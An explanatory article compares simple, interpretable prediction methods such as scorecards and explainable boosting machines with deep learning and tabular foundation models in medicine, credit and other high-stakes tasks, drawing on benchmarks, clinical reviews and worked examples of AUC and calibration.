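# Choosing simpler, verifiable methods over deep learning in safety-critical tasks

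## What counts as a simpler, verifiable method?

Machine learning fits a formula or a program to past examples to make predictions about new cases. Deep learning is the branch that uses neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. It is the dominant method for recognising images, speech and text. Organisations also use it, or consider using it, for jobs that much smaller methods already do, such as estimating a patient's risk of a seizure, deciding on a loan or keeping an aircraft level.

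Researchers have long disagreed about whether simpler methods are less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that this is mostly untrue where outcomes are noisy, as they are in medicine, credit and crime.

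The dispute matters most for safety-critical tasks and high-stakes decisions. A task is safety-critical if a failure can injure or kill someone, as in braking a car or dosing insulin. A decision is high-stakes if it puts a person's liberty, money or medical care at risk, as in a bail hearing or a credit application. Some tasks are both. Choosing which advertisement to show is neither, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) accept a black box for that task in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

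### The candidates, from rules to deep networks

Hand-written rules are the simplest option. An expert writes a rule such as "if the pressure exceeds 8 bar, open the valve", without fitting it to data. A lookup table stores an answer for every combination of a few inputs, such as the ignition timing for each engine speed and load. Classical control methods steer a physical system with a short formula. The most common is the PID controller, which measures the gap between the system's actual state and its target. It computes a correction from the present gap, the gap accumulated over time and the rate at which the gap is changing. An engineer sets one number for each of these three terms.

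Most of the other candidates learn from tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as patient records or loan files. Linear regression multiplies each input by a fitted weight and adds the results. Logistic regression does the same, then converts the sum into a probability. A scorecard is a linear model cut down to a few inputs with small whole-number weights, so a person can add up the points by hand. A small decision tree sorts cases through a short series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a prediction to each path.

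An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ might be age and f₁ the curve that gives age's contribution. These curves make the model more flexible than a linear one, in which the score must rise or fall with age at a constant rate. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, and Rudin points out that an additive model can follow that shape. Every scorecard is a linear model and every linear model is an additive model, so the more general types can still express the simpler ones.

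Gradient-boosted trees are hard to interpret together, even though each tree is easy to read. Training fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) gives the example of a model with 200 trees of depth 4. One prediction from it depends on the answers to as many as 800 questions, and a measurement such as blood pressure may come up in dozens of trees with a different threshold each time. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a patient has to retrace the patient's path through all 200 trees.

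Gradient-boosted trees are not deep learning, but they are black boxes too. They often beat neural networks on tabular data, which shows that deep learning wasn't needed for those tables, but not that a scorecard would have done as well. To show that, the comparison has to include a scorecard.

A boosted model can have many trees and still be readable. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine, which consists of many small trees that each use a single input. All the trees that use age, for example, add up to one curve, which fits in one plot. The method can then add some terms for pairs of inputs. The result is an additive model that a person can inspect in full.

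Deep networks are the furthest from simple, verifiable methods. They now include tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, often simulated ones, and can predict on a new table without training on it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) studies the internals of one such model and describes its processing as opaque, unlike that of the older models it has begun to replace.

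### A scorecard worked through

Very ill patients often have seizures that produce no visible convulsions. Only continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, will show them, and it takes a lot of staff and equipment. The 2HELPS2B score estimates which patients will have a seizure while on the monitor. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built it from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. Rudin was one of the team. It has six items:

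| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges (short bursts that may themselves be seizure activity) | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both sides | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| Isolated epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
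| An earlier seizure | 1 |

A man has known epilepsy (1 point), and his EEG shows periodic discharges on the left side (1 point) at 2.5 per second (1 point). His total of 3 points corresponds to a 50% risk of seizure. Without the history of epilepsy, he would have 2 points and a 27% risk. If a brief rhythmic discharge appears overnight, his total rises from 3 to 5 points and his risk to 88%. A doctor can work this out at the bedside. The printed risks fit a single formula, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)), which is logistic regression with the weights restricted to whole numbers.

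Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, then tried the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Points | Predicted risk | Observed, 2017 | Observed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 (2020: 5 or more) | 88% | 84% | 93% |

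They also turned the points into instructions for how long to monitor a patient. A patient with 0 points after a one-hour recording needs no more monitoring, one with 1 point needs about 12 hours, and one with 2 or more needs at least 24. The score underestimates the risk at 2 points in both groups of patients, but anyone with the table can see this and allow for it.

In this example and many others like it, however, people do the hard perceptual work before the simple model is applied. Trained reviewers look at the EEG and name the patterns, and the 2HELPS2B scorecard only combines their findings.

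### Measuring accuracy

The AUC (area under the curve), one of two measures used in almost every comparison of models, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients had seizures and scored 3 and 1, while three patients had none and scored 0, 1 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient who had seizures with one who didn't. The patient who scored 3 outranks all three patients without seizures. The patient who scored 1 outranks one, ties with one and ranks below one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. 2HELPS2B had an AUC of 0.819 in the original data and 0.804 in the new patients.

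Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 12% risk of seizure, about 12 of them should have one. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would see a 6% risk for a group in which about 12 in 100 will have a seizure.

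In the seizure study, Struck and colleagues also cut a standard logistic regression model down to the same limits as 2HELPS2B. Its AUC of 0.821 was practically identical to that of 2HELPS2B, but its average calibration error was 8.9%, compared with 2.7% for 2HELPS2B. Crude rounding can worsen calibration in this way. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1 and many weights around 0.3. These round to 5, 6 and zeros, which removes everything the small weights contributed. The algorithm behind 2HELPS2B searches among whole-number scorecards directly.

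The simpler model performed slightly worse. Logistic regression with no limit on inputs and no rounding used 21 variables and reached an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%. In a thousand random pairs of one positive and one negative case, it would rank about 18 more pairs correctly than the simpler model.

AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues describe a model for in vitro fertilisation whose reported AUC was too high because the test included many obvious cases.

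### Simple, readable, verifiable, accurate

People arguing about AI use "simple", "interpretable" (or "readable"), "verifiable" and "accurate" almost interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A simple model has few parts. A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its whole calculation. *DNAMite* (2024) offers a practical test of whether a collection of simple plots describes the model completely. A model is formally verifiable if a mathematical proof can show that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. An accurate model predicts well on cases that were not used to build it.

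Any of the four properties can be present without the others. In the 2020 seizure study, 22.3% of patients had a seizure. A model that returned 22.3% for everybody would be as simple and readable as a model can be, and it would provably never output a risk above 25%. It would also be perfectly calibrated on that group of patients. But its AUC would be 0.5, so it would be useless for telling which patients were more likely to have a seizure.

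A simple model can be unreadable if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is a black box because its formula is unpublished, though its documentation suggests that people could follow it if they were allowed to see it. A larger model can also be easier to understand than a smaller one. A loan model built from several small parts, such as one for length of credit history and another for past defaults, is bigger than a five-line scorecard but may better match how a loan officer thinks. A model can also be verifiable without being readable, since software can prove limits on the output of some small neural networks that nobody can read.

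A model that is simple to use may be hard to find. CART, the standard method for growing decision trees, dates from 1984 and never goes back to fix a bad early question. Rudin and colleagues show that on one classic test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 endpoints that was right 69% of the time on new cases. A modern program that searches for the best tree overall found one with 9 endpoints that was right 73% of the time. Someone who tried only CART would have concluded that small trees are inaccurate.

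### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; final version 2019) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start. Many organisations would like to keep the black box and add an explanation, and the paper is the usual starting point for this debate. It suggests a rule that would ban black boxes for certain decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well, and a weaker rule that would only require sellers to report how well interpretable models did.

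In an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so the man in the example has a 50% risk because he has 3 points. A post-hoc explanation is an approximate account of a black box's output, usually produced by a second, simpler model after the black box is trained. That account cannot be right everywhere, because if it were, one could use it in place of the black box.

Rudin points out that an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If a bank refuses 1,000 loans and uses such a model to give each applicant a reason, about 100 applicants will get a reason from a model that did not match the decision in their case, and they can't tell that this has happened.

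The bank could catch those cases by running both models on every file, but this would not reveal an explanation that reaches the same answer for different reasons. That seems the more serious objection. Models of reoffending typically use age and criminal record but not race. Since age and record correlate with race in US data, an explanation model could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race that the original never applied. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016. It fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. Whether it does remains unclear, because the COMPAS formula is secret.

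The two best-known tools for post-hoc explanation are SHAP, which divides a single prediction into a contribution from each input, and LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as informative if it helps someone who already knows the prediction narrow down how the model could behave on other cases. They prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of small depth, which are already fairly simple. The result concerns what follows with certainty, and a user who also knows that the model responds smoothly to its inputs can learn more.

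In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) cautiously conclude that an accurate black box plus explanations performs well and that their results lean against Rudin. They rebuilt black boxes from explanations of them by adding up the effect that each explanation assigned to each input. Across 13 real datasets, the SHAP version reproduced 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs and the LIME version 54%. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model, 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP and 0.883 for a linear model.

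The black boxes were more accurate than the additive model, but only by about 17 pairs in a thousand. The additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, and an explainable boosting machine might have closed some of the gap. The results support explanations less than they appear to, because even the better explanation leaves out a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. It is likely to miss the reason when an applicant is refused because of an unusual combination of circumstances. An organisation that could accept a score of 0.895 could also have used the additive model, which scored slightly higher and needs no second model to explain it.

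## Do simple models match deep learning on tabular data?

Gradient-boosted trees were for years the most accurate models for tabular data, but tabular foundation models have now overtaken them on the main public benchmarks. Neither kind of model is interpretable. Interpretable models rank lower, but the difference in accuracy is smaller than the rankings imply. On many tables, the explainable boosting machine comes within 0.01 AUC of models ranked far above it. Linear models do as well on some tables but are much less accurate on others.

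### How neural networks caught up with trees

*Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?* (2022), by Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux, compared tree ensembles with neural networks on 45 datasets. The trees performed better, and further experiments suggested three reasons. First, real outcomes often jump at a threshold, as when a lender refuses everyone below a certain income, whereas neural networks tend to learn smooth curves. When the researchers smoothed out the jumps, the trees lost accuracy and the networks lost hardly any. Second, useless columns reduced the accuracy of standard networks more than that of trees. Third, a tree splits on one column at a time, which suits tables because each column means something by itself, while a standard network treats the original columns no differently from arbitrary mixtures of them. When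 the researchers mixed the columns at random, the networks outperformed the trees.

TabArena, a continually updated benchmark, followed in 2025. Its maintainers reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, removing duplicates, artificial data and tables that nobody would need predictions from. To compare the methods fairly, they tried up to 200 settings for each and combined the predictions from the best ones.

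TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of methods, and the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Equal Elo ratings mean even odds. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. The zero point is arbitrary, and TabArena sets it by giving 1000 points to a random forest (an older method that averages many decision trees) with default settings. Ratings also depend on which other methods are in the pool, so they are comparable only within one table. For example, Google's foundation model TabFM has 1781 points among the 99 methods listed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and 1883 among the 37 in *Thinking in Depth* (2026).

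On the first TabArena leaderboard, conventional neural networks had caught up with gradient-boosted trees. A blend of tuned RealMLP networks led with 1569 points, and a blend of LightGBM tree models had 1532. Without blending, however, the best method was CatBoost, which also uses boosted trees. TabPFNv2, the foundation model at the time, could handle only the 33 of 51 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, but it led on those.

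### Predicting without training on the table

An ordinary model learns from a table by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the rows. A tabular foundation model, such as Cheng and colleagues' TabAbax, has weights that are already fixed when a user supplies the table.

Its training data come from a program that generates artificial tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, picks a random function for each link, and generates rows from the result. It uses some of the quantities as columns and one as the outcome, then hides the outcome in some of the rows. The neural network receives all the rows and predicts the hidden outcomes, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The first stage of training repeats this 500,000 times with 64 tables at a time, or about 32 million tables in total. The network learns a general procedure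 for using cases with known outcomes to predict the outcome of a new case.

Suppose a hospital wants to make a prediction for a new patient using the records of 1,000 past patients. It gives the network all 1,000 records, with their outcomes, and the new patient's record. The network condenses each record into a short list of numbers, compares the new patient's list with the others, and returns a probability, all without changing its weights. Cheng and colleagues cite research which found that quite different models of this type end with a simple similarity-based step, so the prediction relies on the past patients who most resemble the new one.

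A doctor cannot check why two patients count as alike in that last step, because the similarity is between lists of numbers that the network computed. The classifier has about 29 million weights, none of them specific to the hospital, and it provides no formula for this table that anyone could inspect. Cheng and colleagues also warn that mislabelled or unrepresentative records in the input can degrade predictions without any sign of a problem.

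Cheng and colleagues also note that the network may do worse on very noisy problems, though they have not measured the effect. The program discards invented tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, so the network is trained on few such problems. This matters for high-stakes uses because medicine, credit and crime are noisy in this way, and they are the fields in which Rudin expects simple models to suffice.

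### Where the lead shrinks

TabArena tests each method on rows chosen at random from the same table as its training data. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere is in a harder position, because none of its own patients were in the training data. *Beyond IID* (June 2026, revised November), by Lennart Purucker, Andrej Tschalzev and colleagues, introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that covers such cases. (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", the usual assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.)

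BeyondArena has 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128 candidates, with between 100 and a million training rows. Some of its tests split rows at random between training and test data. In grouped tests, the rows from a given hospital, country or customer are either all in the training data or all in the test data. In temporal tests, the model has to predict cases that are later than those it learned from. When the researchers split two grouped datasets at random instead, the ranking of the models changed. Its correlation with the proper, grouped ranking was only 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, where 1 would mean no change.

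The study compared 11 models. The foundation models did best on small tables with random test splits. They were significantly better than all the other models on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another fifth. They clearly lost to conventional neural networks or trees on 42 datasets. Purucker and colleagues then checked which features of a dataset predicted a poor result for the best foundation model. The only reliable predictors were more than 100,000 training rows and a grouped test split. Temporal splits had looked difficult mainly because 57% of the tables with them have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the other tables.

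The conventional methods had the advantage of being tuned and blended, whereas the foundation models ran as supplied. Two of the foundation models could not run on the largest tables, so the benchmark gave them the scores of a default random forest there. That substitution doesn't fully explain the result, because two other foundation models that did run on the largest tables also fell far behind.

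A new model narrowed these gaps in September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it ranks first on both benchmarks. On TabArena, the default version has an Elo rating of 1866, against 1474 for the best conventional network and 1404 for the best boosted trees. These ratings imply that it should beat that network on about nine datasets in ten. On BeyondArena, tuned and blended conventional networks kept the lead on grouped, temporal and very large data, but among tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on the grouped and temporal tests.

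The grouped results are not fully comparable because, in some of those tables, Prior Labs let its own models use the column that identifies the group, which BeyondArena's standard procedure removes. *Beyond IID* had found that an earlier TabPFN improved substantially without the benchmark's handling of groups, so part of the progress may come from this change.

The benchmarks and the leading model also come partly from the same people. Purucker, who led BeyondArena, works at Prior Labs, and Frank Hutter, who supervised Purucker on the project, co-founded the company. Four of BeyondArena's ten authors declare an affiliation with it. The team published the data and code, and the paper openly reports where TabPFN loses, so the overlap is no reason to dismiss the results. But the choice of datasets and how to prepare them affects rankings, and people with a stake in the outcome made some of those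 choices.

In the October 2026 rankings that Cheng and colleagues print, a model from a newer family, Kumo-Tabular, has already overtaken the default TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena. Such changes at the top often mean little. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared up to 20 top models on each of ten public leaderboards, including TabArena. For every pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average was ahead by a meaningful amount, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead if up to a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one of these checks. This is a reason to ignore small differences between leading models, but not the gap between them and linear models, which are hundreds of points lower.

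### Where readable models stand

The first TabArena leaderboard included two types of readable model. The explainable boosting machine came 22nd of 44 entries, with 1292 points after tuning and blending. Linear models scored 919 at best, which was lower than the score of a random forest with default settings. In October 2026, *Thinking in Depth* compared 37 methods, and linear models were still near the bottom, with an average rank of 31.

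The explainable boosting machine trails partly because tuning and blending help other methods more. With default settings it scored 1202 points, close to LightGBM's 1206. Blending also makes a readable model harder to read, because a person then has to follow several models.

Elo counts only who wins, so a win by 0.002 is worth as much as a win by 0.2. The AUCs behind the ratings give a different picture. The table shows seven of TabArena's datasets, with tuned but unblended versions of the readable models and blended versions of the others:

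| What the model predicts | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Neural network (RealMLP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will give blood again | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.742 |
| Who is a bad credit risk | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| Who will respond to a marketing campaign | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Which customers will leave | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.927 |
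| Who will default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Who will accept a bank's offer | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Which airline passengers are satisfied | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| *Elo, all 51 datasets* | *882* | *1236* | *1532* | *1569* |

The explainable boosting machine's Elo rating is 333 points below the neural network's, so it should lose to the network on 87% of datasets. But on these seven datasets, its AUC is at most 0.009 lower. For credit-card default, the difference is 0.003, or three correctly ranked pairs in a thousand. For bad credit risks, it is 0.009, but each model's AUC varied by about 0.02 from one random test to the next.

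The linear model is less dependable. It at least matches the explainable boosting machine on the first three rows and beats every other model on the first. But it is 0.11 behind the neural network in predicting which customers will leave. A linear relationship evidently fits only some of these problems, and one has to try the model to find out which.

The explainable boosting machine also clearly loses on some datasets. On the marketing campaign, TabPFNv2 reached 0.919, which was 0.014 higher. The gaps can be much larger in regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no. On a TabArena dataset of noise from aircraft wing sections in a wind tunnel, the typical error was 1.96 decibels for the explainable boosting machine, 1.11 for RealMLP and 4.75 for the linear model. This noise depends on the combined effect of speed, angle and frequency, which an additive model with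 a few pairwise terms cannot fully represent. For predicting concrete strength, however, the explainable boosting machine's error was only 7% above the neural network's, while the linear model's was nearly double.

Relative measures of error can mislead as well. TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which a method's error would fall if one switched to the best method for each dataset. If the best model on a dataset has an AUC of 0.998 and another has 0.997, the second has an improvability of 33%, although it correctly ranks only one fewer pair of positive and negative cases per thousand. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 trailed a rival on this measure mainly because of two datasets on which its AUC was already above 0.997.

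Comparisons designed around readable models are more favourable to them. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. It concluded from 68,500 runs that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

A July 2026 study goes further, at first sight. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six methods on 40 datasets, and the explainable boosting machine had the highest mean AUC of all:

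| Method | All 40 datasets | 24 real datasets | 16 synthetic datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 |
| RuleFit (a weighted list of rules) | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 |

The other two methods were versions of a new one that Krishnamoorthy was proposing, and both scored lower than these four, so the author had no reason to favor the explainable boosting machine. It ranked first because of its results on the synthetic datasets, which Krishnamoorthy built to test how methods handle combinations of inputs. On the real datasets, LightGBM was ahead by 0.0014, which is too little to matter in most uses. The study shows that a readable model can equal boosted trees, but it included no neural network, so it doesn't show how a readable model compares with the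 newest foundation models. Prior Labs' tables don't make that comparison either, because they omit both linear models and the explainable boosting machine.

Krishnamoorthy also counted the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect. The average explainable boosting machine had 3,273 entries in its curves and pairwise tables, almost as many as the 3,415 endpoints in LightGBM's trees. The entries are easier to take in, since a plot can show hundreds of them as one curve, but the model is still far longer than a six-line scorecard. RuleFit needed only 131 terms. Its AUC on the real datasets was 0.009 lower than LightGBM's, which is a fair estimate of how much AUC a much shorter model loses on ordinary tables.

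The largest comparison of readable models, by Billa and colleagues, used 216 datasets but tested the models only against one another. The results can help someone choose between a tree and an additive model, but they can't show how much accuracy either loses compared with a black box.

### Average accuracy and safety

These benchmarks contain few of the decisions that matter most for safety. TabArena's datasets include diamond and used Fiat prices, food delivery times and shopping coupon use, along with some medical and credit data. Its maintainers left out control problems, such as steering a machine, and datasets that raise ethical concerns. *Beyond IID* also excludes tasks with obvious ethical problems. These exclusions are sensible for a public benchmark, but they remove some of the cases where a wrong prediction does the most harm.

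Both benchmarks score models on yes-or-no outcomes by AUC, which doesn't measure calibration. The scores also treat all mistakes alike, even though a missed seizure is worse than an unnecessary hour of monitoring.

A small difference in AUC is not always harmless either. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will have a seizure, which makes 990,000 pairs of a patient who will and a patient who won't, and a hospital monitors the 200 patients a model ranks highest. A model that ranks one of the 100 last but is otherwise perfect gets 9,900 pairs wrong, so its AUC is 0.99, and the hospital misses that patient. Another model ranks all 100 just below 99 patients who won't have a seizure. It also gets 9,900 pairs wrong and has an AUC of 0.99, but the hospital catches every seizure.

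## Do simple models match deep learning in medicine?

Simple models are usually almost as accurate as complex ones when they predict from one set of answers or test results per patient. The clearest exception is hospital monitoring, where a boosted-tree model that uses repeated measurements is much more accurate than the standard bedside score. This pattern is often hard to see in published accuracy figures because flawed evaluations have inflated many of them.

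### Unfair comparisons

Clinical researchers usually reserve "machine learning" for methods more flexible than regression, such as decision trees, random forests and neural networks. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compares how well these methods and logistic regression predict. It covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tried both on clinical data, with a total of 282 AUC comparisons.

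The reviewers checked each comparison for five flaws that could make it unfair. The first was testing a model on patients whose data had influenced its design, or not explaining how the model was tested. The other four were differences in how a study treated the two methods: giving them different inputs, pre-selecting inputs for only one, grouping measurements into broad bands for only one, or adjusting for a rare outcome with only one. The reviewers rated the 145 comparisons that clearly avoided all five flaws as having a low risk of bias, and the other 137 as having a high risk.

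Christodoulou and colleagues measured differences in ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)), which stretches the scale near 1. The average difference was 0.00 in comparisons at low risk of bias and 0.34 in favor of machine learning in those at high risk, equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. So the apparent advantage came from comparisons with flaws or missing details. The 95% confidence interval for the low-risk average runs from −0.18 to 0.18, which at an AUC of 0.80 allows a true difference of about 0.03 in either direction.

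The most common problem was unclear or possibly biased testing, which affected 48 of the 71 studies. This flaw tends to favour flexible methods. For example, a researcher might try 50 settings of a neural network and report the one that does best on the test patients. Some settings will do well by luck, and picking the best result favours those settings. Ordinary logistic regression has no settings to try, so it doesn't benefit in this way.

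The review provides little evidence about deep learning. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer and only three used more. Half of all the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and 56 of the 71 did not address calibration.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, object that an average over many datasets doesn't explain why machine learning does better on some and worse on others. They also want researchers to check stability, meaning whether a model refitted to a different sample of the same size gives the same patient a similar risk. Flexible methods need more data to be stable. In one study they cite, random forests needed more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression. Regression models often have too little data as well. In a review they cite,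 73% had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

Newer reviews still find that models are poorly tested. In *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined models that predict which stroke patients will remain disabled even after doctors reopen the blocked artery. Four regression models had an average AUC of 0.83, and 18 machine-learning models had an average of 0.81. Most of these models used data from different groups of patients, so the averages don't show which method is better. The highest AUC, 0.981, came from a study of 45 patients, and the reviewers rated every model's analysis at high risk of bias.

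One of the stroke studies tried several methods on the same 115 patients. Plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.56 on test data. A penalised version, which shrinks the weights so that they don't fit chance patterns, reached 0.90, slightly above the two machine-learning methods at 0.89 and 0.87. Comparisons that include only plain regression can therefore underestimate how well simple models perform.

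Testing models on patients from another source also remains rare. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes* (2026) covers 14 studies with 64 models, and only two of the studies included such a test.

### Target leakage and the heart-attack survey

Testing a model on new patients can still overstate its accuracy if one of its inputs is a consequence of the outcome, a problem called target leakage. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis, and its records show who received antibiotics. Of the 100 patients with sepsis, 90 received them, as did 50 of the other 900. A model with this one input would have an AUC of 0.92. But doctors prescribed the antibiotics because they already suspected an infection, so the input would not have been available early enough for a useful warning.

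*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in research on a large US health survey. Dozens of studies had used the survey to screen for heart disease and reported AUCs near 0.89. The team trained ten kinds of model on answers from 2022 to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. Of 442,067 respondents, 5.7% reported one.

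With all 39 inputs, every model scored between 0.890 and 0.894. Two of the inputs were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest CT scan. Both can follow from a heart attack or from the tests that come after it. Without them, every model lost about 0.05:

| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two leaking inputs | 15 inputs people can report themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
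| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| Conventional neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| Tabular foundation model (TabICL) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Before the analysis, the team decided that the explainable boosting machine would count as no worse than another model if it trailed by at most 0.005. It met that standard against all nine other models on every set of inputs. Without the leaking inputs, even plain logistic regression trailed the foundation model by only 0.0035.

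Leakage raised all the scores about equally, so it did not favour complex models within this study. But it misleads people who compare scores across studies. Someone who sees 0.89 for a neural network with leaking inputs and 0.84 for a scorecard without them may attribute the difference to the model rather than the leakage.

The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds. TabICL took 1,153.8 seconds, or about 19 minutes, on a graphics processor, and an older version of TabPFN took 642.5 seconds. The team didn't try to speed up the published foundation models, so a hospital could probably narrow the gap. The difference would hardly matter for a single patient in a clinic.

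Several other choices affected the results more than the type of model did. The team followed a common practice and gave the rare heart-attack cases extra weight when training the conventional models. Their predicted risks were then off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. Without the extra weight, the explainable boosting machine's error fell to 0.3 points. The foundation models, which used no extra weighting, were off by about one point.

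The cut-off for flagging people also mattered. With a single cut-off for everyone, the explainable boosting machine flagged 89% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75% of the women, and boosted trees had almost the same gap. Because the explainable model is readable, the team could edit its terms for sex and adjust each group's starting score, which cut the gap to about one percentage point. Separate cut-offs for men and women worked equally well and don't require a readable model.

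The team also used the readable model to check post-hoc explanations, since its most important inputs are known exactly. Only about six of LIME's top ten inputs were in the true top ten, regardless of computing time.

When the team applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, every AUC fell by less than 0.002. This suggests that the models perform consistently from one year to the next, but it doesn't show that they would work elsewhere, because both years come from the same survey in the same country. The survey also asks survivors about past heart attacks, and predicting future ones is a different and probably harder task.

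### Calibration against known risks

Nobody knows a real patient's true risk. Researchers see only whether the event happened, so they have to judge calibration from groups of patients. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) avoided this problem by simulating patients with known true risks. Ebrahim registered the plan, including the rules for calling one model better than another, before starting the main simulation in October 2026.

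The study compared three foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression corrected so that its average predicted risk equals the observed event rate.

The 48 core scenarios combined four types of relationship between inputs and risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four sample sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients). In the simplest type, each of the eight inputs added a fixed amount per unit to the log-odds, as logistic regression assumes. The others had curved effects, effects that depended on a second input, or a different conversion from score to risk.

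The main measure was the average gap between predicted and true risk:

gap = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − c(pᵢ)|

Here pᵢ is the risk that the model gives patient i, and c(pᵢ) is the average true risk of patients who receive that prediction. Ebrahim called a foundation model better or worse than the regression only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay beyond 0.01, or beyond 0.003 at the 3% event rate. The counts across the 48 scenarios were:

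| Model | Better than regression | Equivalent | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 4 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 2 | 44 | 0 | 2 |

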